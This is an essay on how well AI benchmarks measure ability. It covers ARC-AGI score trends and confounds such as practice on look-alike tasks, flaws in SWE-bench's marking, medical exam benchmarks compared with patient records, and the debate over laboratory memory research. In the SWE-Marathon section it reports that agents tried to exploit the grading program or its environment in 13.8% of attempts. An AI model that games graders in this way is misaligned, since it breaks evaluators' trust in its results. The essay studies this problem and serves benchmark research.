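The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that each task was solvable. If ordinary people can solve a task without training, a model's failure on it is less likely to come from missing expertise or an unclear question. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

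The secret tasks come in two sets. The organisers test commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers and accepting a small risk of a leak. They use the fully private set for competitions in which entrants' programs run offline.

### From near zero to near saturation

Early language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0%, and ARC Prize reported in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 5% and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 18%. A program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations had already scored about 20% in 2020. Scores jumped in December 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o3, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

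ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. According to IntuitionLabs, no system scored above 5% in early 2025. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6% for a single model and 54% for a system built around one. The table shows how scores rose on both tests, with the cost where ARC Prize gave one.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
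|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
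| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq's system | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

The competition score comes from the fully private set, and the others come from the semi-private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning program in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and that four teams passed the 85% target.

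On ARC Prize's leaderboard, ten models released between June and November 2026 score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Such different models are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so the missing 1.5% probably comes from one or two faulty or ambiguous tasks.

### What the gains showed

In 2024, Chollet thought that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier language model could. In his view, older models retrieved ready-made routines from memory, while o3 combined them into new ones by searching through possible lines of reasoning. He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, and that early tests suggested it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

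Part of o3's gain came from using more compute. Going from 6 attempts per task to 1,024 took 172 times as much compute and added about 12 points. At the time, paying a person to solve a task cost roughly $5. Less than two years later, Claude Opus 4.8 matched o3's best result for about one seven-thousandth of the price, so compute at test time no longer explains the scores.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The test tasks were new but could share ideas with the public ones. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde says that every concept in the public evaluation tasks also occurs in the training tasks. Vakde's small network, trained from scratch on these puzzles alone, scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks after an hour and a half. It reached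 only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so learning the shared concepts helps much less there.

The foundation itself now suspects that the leading models have practised extensively on ARC-style tasks. Developers can ask a model to invent such tasks, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that this has probably happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the official ARC colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only digits.

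That is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC-AGI data, but weak evidence that it included millions of imitations. The public tasks have been on the web since 2019, and code that displays them in colour is easy to find. The falling cost per task fits both explanations, since a model trained on a kind of task needs less reasoning to solve it.

Prior training on similar tasks matters more for ARC-AGI than for most tests because ARC-AGI is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. That efficiency depends on how much experience the system needed, but the score only records whether its answers were right. Two models that score 95% on ARC-AGI-2 could have very different efficiency if one had trained on a few hundred such tasks and the other on millions.

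### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces single questions with 135 small games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. No one tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy the pattern in the corner.

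The foundation says that the games test four components of intelligence:

- Exploration means acting in order to get information.
- Modelling means turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting means working out what counts as winning.
- Planning and execution means finding a route to the goal and correcting it along the way.

Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. To check that games were different enough, the designers tried to write one program that solved two of them. If that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. After the first level, random play should succeed at most once in 10,000 tries.

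The foundation also made ARC-AGI-3's secret games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 secret ones (55 semi-private and 55 fully private), whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every secret one.

### Scoring by number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency directly by counting actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level score is

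(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit for a level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A model that completed the first four levels at the human pace would score 10/21, or 48%. At half that pace it would score 12%, and if it completed only the first level at half pace, it would score about 1%.

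The baseline *h* was originally the action count of the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could set an almost unbeatable standard under this rule. Three weeks after release, the organisers switched to the median player among those who completed the level. They also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15 so that one poor level would no longer stop an otherwise excellent player from reaching 100%. Together, the changes increased scores by about half a percentage point.

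A player who scores 100% is still better than average, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers solved each one. On the 25 public games, testers completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers solved the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

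### The rule against prepared systems

The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is meant to exclude systems built or trained for the benchmark. The foundation compares an eligible system to a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of the test. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. Scores from special software go on a separate community leaderboard.

An experiment before launch supports the rule. Researchers built software based on three public games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it on a version of one game, but 0% both with and without it on another.

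The foundation also concluded from this that trouble reading the grids is not what holds models back. That does not follow, because the software let the model analyse past screens with Python code. A model that needs code to find the objects on a screen may well have trouble reading the screen as digits.

The rule can keep out special software but not special training, because anyone can write look-alike games and train a model on them.

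### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Its review of 160 replays found that the models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. Although the games require no cultural knowledge, the models also mistook them for old games such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, which lowered their scores because they wasted actions on the wrong rules.

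The software around the model also held scores down. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

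Chollet accepted this kind of change. He still rules out software made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports two scores. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the developer's own method summarises long histories.

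ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the results that nearly saturated the benchmark in September 2026. The table gives semi-private scores, including later ones from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
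| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The leaderboard lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it is almost certainly the Provider Adapter score. Scores in the Standard column are not perfectly comparable either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a prompt change, made after the March tests, that invites models to carry notes forward.

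With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. The best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt.

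The better column to use depends on what counts as part of the skill. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with the human testers. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra's scores under that harness suggest that this matters a lot, since it scored 35.2% with no hidden reasoning and 17.5% with a little. A model without hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

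Neither column includes systems built for the test. One such system reached about 99% on the public games in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has a model write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan. The winner of the offline competition scored 72.56% on the secret games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about the rules with short sequences of actions and saved the confirmed and rejected rules in files.

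### What the Witness puzzles separate

A rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months could come from better learning, better memory between turns, or practice on similar games. Anthropic had not explained Claude Opus 5's jump in July, and The Decoder suggested targeted training as a plausible cause. ARC-AGI-3 alone can't distinguish these causes, because each game hides the rules, the goal and the meaning of the screen at the same time.

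*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces similar games that allow some of this separation. The player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules decide which paths are valid, as in the video game *The Witness*. Researchers can show the board as labelled text or raw numbers, and can reveal the rules.

Revealing the rules raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8 on a metric like ARC-AGI-3's, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, and general advice of the same length, without the rules, raised it to 9.1. Qwen could not use the rules even when it had them. On an ordinary test with hidden rules, both models would have lost points, and their scores would not have shown that they failed for different reasons.

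The format of the board also affected scores. When raw numbers replaced the labelled text, Opus 5's score barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0 and Kimi K3 from 24.6 to 8.7, which reversed the order of those two. ARC-AGI-3 uses raw numbers, so some models probably score lower on it partly because they read that format badly.

These puzzles also help check whether near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect a general ability to discover rules. GPT-6 Astra solved only 23% of the levels in the secret Witness games. This doesn't prove that its ARC-AGI-3 score is inflated, because the levels get much harder as a game goes on and the baseline comes from members of the research team, not the general public. But two tests of the same ability should roughly agree on which models are better. Opus 5 scored slightly above GPT-6 Astra on the first five levels of the Witness games and far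 below it on ARC-AGI-3.

Training on look-alike games can teach some general ability as well as familiarity with that kind of game, at least to a small model. After Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public games, its score on secret games with new rules rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and its scores on four other tests of rule discovery rose by about 4 points on average.

### Four components and one score

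ARC-AGI's design controls several confounds well. Secret tasks prevent models from remembering answers, the absence of words removes most reading difficulties, and human testing filters out unfair questions. Confounds that remain include practice on similar tasks, models reading grids as digits, and memory between turns.

ARC-AGI-3 measures several abilities at once. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, find the goal and carry out a plan. If success at each step were independent, a model that managed each one 30% of the time would complete all four less than 1% of the time. The spring 2026 scores could therefore reflect moderate ability at every step or complete failure at one. Replays suggest that the models failed for different reasons. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 tended to have the right idea but not commit to it.

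A score near 100% is easier to interpret, because a model needs all four components to reach it on these games. It doesn't show that the four are one capability, because Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B failed at different components. Testers could learn more by giving models a game's goal, then its rules, and comparing the scores. ARC Prize could start with the 25 public games, since it has already written a strategy for each.

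## Tests taken from real work: SWE-bench and clinical records

ARC-AGI's designers exclude language, instructions and cultural knowledge so that a low score has fewer possible causes. Designers of realistic tests start with a job somebody needed done and keep most of what it required. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software.

### From a bug report to a test question

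Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website where each project has its own repository of files. Users open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the official code. Pull requests often include new tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

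Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this material into 2,294 tasks in three steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.
3. They ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

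The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch, a file listing the lines to change. It never sees the tests. A patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, as well as a median of 51 other tests that check whether older features still work.

Each SWE-bench task is based on a change that a user wanted and a maintainer accepted in some form, so the benchmark is directly linked to work people need.

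### What one task demands

The average issue has 195 words, and the average project has about 438,000 lines of code in some 3,000 files. The original fix changes about 33 of those lines. To match it, a model has to:

- understand a report that a user may have written loosely
- find the few relevant lines
- work out why the code misbehaves
- design a fix that leaves other features alone
- write valid code in the patch format
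- guess any details that the tests check but the issue leaves out.

A failure can come from any of these. In one example, the documentation program Sphinx formatted a section wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that turned the setting off. It scored zero on the task, the same as a model that never found the function.

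Jimenez and colleagues measured some of the factors separately. Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and only 43% of its patches were well formed enough to apply to the code. Giving it the files that the original fix had changed raised its score to 4.8%. Hiding most of the code in those files, except the lines near the change, raised it to 5.9%. Finding the right place to edit was therefore part of the difficulty, but Claude 2 still failed more than 90% of the tasks with this help.

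### Answers in the question and errors in the marking

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared 251 passing patches by GPT-4 with the original fixes. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Another 78 (31%) passed the tests although they were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code from the original fix. The other 91 patches would give GPT-4 a score of 4.0%, compared with the published 12.47%. The published score also counts 35 further patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed.

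Whether a solution in the issue comments undermines a result depends on what the test is meant to measure. Copying the solution is realistic, because a programmer who found it would use it, but copying is poor evidence that a model can solve the problem itself. GPT-4 may also not have been given some of these solutions, because Jimenez and colleagues describe the input as the issue text and the code, without comments.

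SWE-bench's tests are weak partly because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that, among patches from three coding systems that had passed SWE-bench's tests, 7.8% failed when run against all of the projects' tests.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests that would pass with either the system's patch or the original fix and fail with the other. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the original fix. Different behaviour can be acceptable, so they inspected 77 such patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that weak marking raised the systems' scores by about 6 percentage points.

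In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The original fix corrected the check. The model's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so SymPy no longer reported coordinates that really were imaginary. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. They estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the set as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

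The screening did not remove leaked solutions. Aleithan and colleagues found that 37 of GPT-4's 112 passing patches on the Verified set relied on them, about the same share as before.

Models' scores climbed until early 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description:

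- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three bugs, and the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

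The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 often failed. It still means about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the task description did not. When OpenAI tested for contamination, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another fix when given only the task's ID.

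These examples prove that the models remember some tasks, but not how much memory raises their scores. Earlier evidence is mixed. Jimenez and colleagues found in 2023 that most models did about as well on pull requests from before 2023 as on later ones. Aleithan and colleagues collected issues from after the models' training, excluded those with leaked solutions, and found that GPT-4 solved only 0.55%. The new issues may also have been harder, which the matched problems in GSM1k were designed to rule out.

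Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, as a successor to SWE-bench. It was designed to have longer tasks and less contamination. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 projects and exclude trivial edits. The original fixes average 107 lines across four files.

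To reduce contamination, SWE-bench Pro takes 731 public and 858 secret problems from projects with copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms. Its creators expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. The other 276 problems come from private code bought from startups. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of those and at least 25.9% of the public ones. This gap is consistent with some contamination of the public set, but the private code may just be harder.

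Deng and colleagues also wrote a list of requirements for each problem, including the names that the tests require. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. But working out exactly what to build is part of a programmer's job, and the list does some of that work for the model. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed request rather than how well it resolves an ambiguous one. The additions make a failure easier to interpret but the task less like ordinary work, which is the trade-off that Campbell and Stanley described.

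The additions did not solve the marking problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

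The two reviews disagreed most about tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Although a program does the marking, deciding whether a test is fair still takes judgement.

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a best score of 80.3% is puzzling. Weak tests make some broken tasks too easy, but those tasks make up less than a tenth of the benchmark. The best model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements. It may have guessed well or remembered the fix, or those tasks may have been less broken than the reviewers thought. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

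### Money, tokens and attempts

Scores on SWE-bench Pro also depend on the spending limit for each attempt. When Deng and colleagues limited each attempt to $2, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6%. Without that limit, GPT-5 solved 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7%, so their ranking reversed.

The limit and the tools also affected why attempts failed. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 choose one cause for each failed attempt under the $2 limit after reading the end of it. Of GPT-5's own 541 failures, 394 ended without a patch, and it attributed 380 of those to misuse of the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 most often ran out of room in its context window. These labels are rough, because one attempt can go wrong in several ways. The counts also contain an error, since they list 789 failures for GPT-4o on 731 tasks. Still, the results suggest that many failures had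 little to do with understanding the code.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied such limits systematically at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 30 million tokens for each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with five attempts per task in each setting. Published tests usually stop at about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens. Raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

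Letting the models submit more than once helped much more, raising scores by an average of 14.4 points between the first submission and the best result. Most of the gain came within three or four submissions. The gain was 16.0 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 12.7 when they didn't. A model earned credit if any of its submissions was correct, so part of the gain comes from having more chances.

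Raising the token limit affected other benchmarks differently. An increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. An increase from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. No single limit is fair for every benchmark, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of limits.

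The most realistic number of submissions is harder to determine. Programmers normally run tests, read the errors and try again, so allowing only one submission is stricter than real work. But the tests in SWE-bench Pro came with the original fix, and a programmer facing a new issue would not have them.

### Few tasks, long attempts

Longer and more realistic tasks cost more to write, run and check, so benchmarks contain fewer of them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 software tasks. Attempts use 27.2 million tokens on average, and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. If a model's true success rate is 30%, its score from one run through 20 tasks has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 500 tasks of the same kind. Two models that score 10 points apart on SWE-Marathon could therefore easily be equally good.

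Agents tried to exploit the grading program or its environment in 13.8% of attempts. A software task offers more ways to do this than a puzzle whose answer is a list of moves, because the agent has a whole computer to work with, so SWE-Marathon needed several layers of checks against shortcuts.

### After the tests pass

After a programmer's change passes the tests, the project's maintainers still have to accept it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the automated tests.

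The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted 68%, although the projects had already merged all 47. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so acceptance on 34% of tasks becomes a score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

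Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's much higher rate of unfair tests comes from problems it chose because o3 often failed them.

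Dividing by 0.68 is the same kind of correction as dividing out a side skill in the product model of a score. It assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models about as often as good patches from people. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points. The reviews also differed from normal ones because the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and they ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. They may also have recognised some of the old human fixes.

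METR does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor could revise the patch after a review. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might get different results. The study is better evidence about the benchmark than about the models' abilities. The benchmark's tasks come from real work, but it leaves out review, revision and the project's standards, so it is a less realistic test of software maintenance than the source of its tasks suggests.

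### Exam questions and patient records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% used public benchmarks based on exams. The most common of these is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a few tidy sentences.

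To see whether MedQA scores carry over to clinical practice, Alaa and colleagues matched each question with ten real cases from a large academic medical centre. They found the cases by searching the assessment and treatment plan section of doctors' notes for the question's correct answer, which was a drug or a diagnosis. They tested seven models on the questions and the cases.

They also reported each model's accuracy on the cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly. A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of that figure and its accuracy on the other cases, *w*, so *w* can be calculated. For Llama 3, 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × *w*, so *w* is about 0.39. The last column of the table gives *w*, which is approximate because the published numbers are rounded.

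| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases after a right MedQA answer | Cases after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

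Every model did worse on the patient cases than on MedQA. Llama 3 rose from sixth on MedQA to first on the cases, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth.

Four of the seven models were about 27 to 36 points more accurate on real cases similar to MedQA questions they had answered correctly than on cases similar to questions they had missed. For GPT-4 the difference was only about 3 points. MedQA therefore seems to measure some knowledge that those four models also use on records, even though it ranks the models badly. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success on similar real cases, because accuracy after a correct answer is only a little higher than overall accuracy. But the overall figure includes the cases that follow a correct answer, which hides much of the difference.

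The patient cases differ from the exam in several ways, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The notes contain many irrelevant details and offer no answer options. GPT-4 often gave no answer, which lowered its score even where it could have answered correctly. The matching is also loose, since two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common. A reasonable treatment can differ from the one the doctor recorded, just as a correct patch can use a different function name from the one a test expects.

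Even the records leave out part of a doctor's work, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write in the note. Privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to share the records, so outsiders can't easily check the marking. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run the comparison themselves and publish only the results.

They suspect that the missing answer options explain much of the drop. Testing the models on MedQA without options, and on the patient cases with options, would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

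## Whether isolated scores predict performance on real tasks

Medical exam scores poorly predicted which model would do best on patient records. Psychologists argued for decades about a similar gap between memory in laboratory experiments and memory in daily life.

### The dispute over laboratory memory

In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how long he took to memorise lists of nonsense syllables. He made about 2,300 syllables by putting a vowel sound between two consonants, then drew them at random to form lists. He read each list aloud at a fixed pace until he could recite it without hesitating.

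Ebbinghaus's reasons for using nonsense syllables would suit a benchmark designer today. Poems and stories evoke associations and interest that change from line to line and disturb the measurement. Nonsense syllables avoid most of these effects, can be combined into endless new lists, and let the experimenter set the exact length. Ebbinghaus also tried lists of numbers, but they had too few elements for thorough tests, a weakness shared by a generator that can make only 48 puzzles.

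Ebbinghaus's lists of nonsense syllables did not isolate memory completely. Some were much harder than others, and his learning times varied about as much as when he memorised parts of Byron's *Don Juan*. He suspected that his mother tongue made some combinations of letters easier.

Ebbinghaus accepted that simplifying the conditions of his experiments made them less like the way memory works in ordinary life. He replied that physicists also use abstractions, such as the frictionless machine, and deal with complicated reality only indirectly.

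Ulric Neisser rejected the laboratory approach to memory research in a 1978 conference talk. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, he complained that laboratory research had discovered little that wasn't obvious, that it neglected practical questions such as why people forget appointments, and that its settings and materials were too unlike daily life for the findings to carry over.

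In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) replied that a lifelike method does not guarantee results that generalise. They criticised a study of witnesses' memories of real traffic accidents, in which only 13 of 500 cases were usable and the researcher could not control what each witness had seen.

They contrasted it with an artificial experiment by Landauer and Bjork, in which people memorised made-up names on a screen. People remembered the names better when the gaps between repetitions grew longer, a rule any student can use.

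In the laboratory, people can hold fewer words in immediate memory if the words take longer to say. Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones, so other researchers predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower than English children on the part of an IQ test that requires repeating digits, but not on the other parts. Field studies confirmed the prediction. The artificial experiment supported a prediction about a real test because it had identified a cause.

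Kvavilashvili and Ellis consider Banaji and Crowder's choice of everyday studies very selective, and point out that Neisser never proposed giving up laboratories. By 1988, Neisser was praising the laboratory work of the previous decade. Most memory researchers came to see laboratory and everyday research as complementary.

*On the demise of everyday memory* (1991) objected to Banaji and Crowder's comparison of memory research with chemistry because people, unlike chemicals, choose and change their surroundings. The objection also applies to some AI systems, since a model with access to code can write a script for Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves.

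Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) argued that the dispute over laboratory and everyday memory research combined three disagreements, about what to study, how to study it and where. The same questions help describe a benchmark. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real work, but a model can't discuss a fix with the maintainers as a programmer would.

### Testing a theory or making a forecast

In 1983, the psychologist Mook argued that many experiments are not meant to generalise to real life. They test a theory's predictions about what will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

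His example was Harry Harlow's research on infant monkeys, which Banaji and Crowder quote at length. Harlow offered the monkeys artificial mothers, one of wire mesh and one of soft cloth. No wild monkey faces that choice, but the monkeys' preference for the cloth mother counted against the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that an observation that closely resembles the thing to be explained may be worse evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose a road is wet because either it rained or someone washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet road, but someone could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but rain explains them much better than road washing does.

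The random names in disguised Blocksworld make the puzzle less like anything people do, but they also make it harder to attribute success to recalled plans.

Whether an isolated test needs to resemble real work therefore depends on what its designers claim.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do something | Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan without meaningful names | A success that shortcuts can't explain |
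| A theory about models is wrong | Models that write one token after another can't backtrack | A result that the theory rules out |
| Higher scorers will do better at a job | Models with higher exam scores will treat patients better | Scores on both, for the same models |

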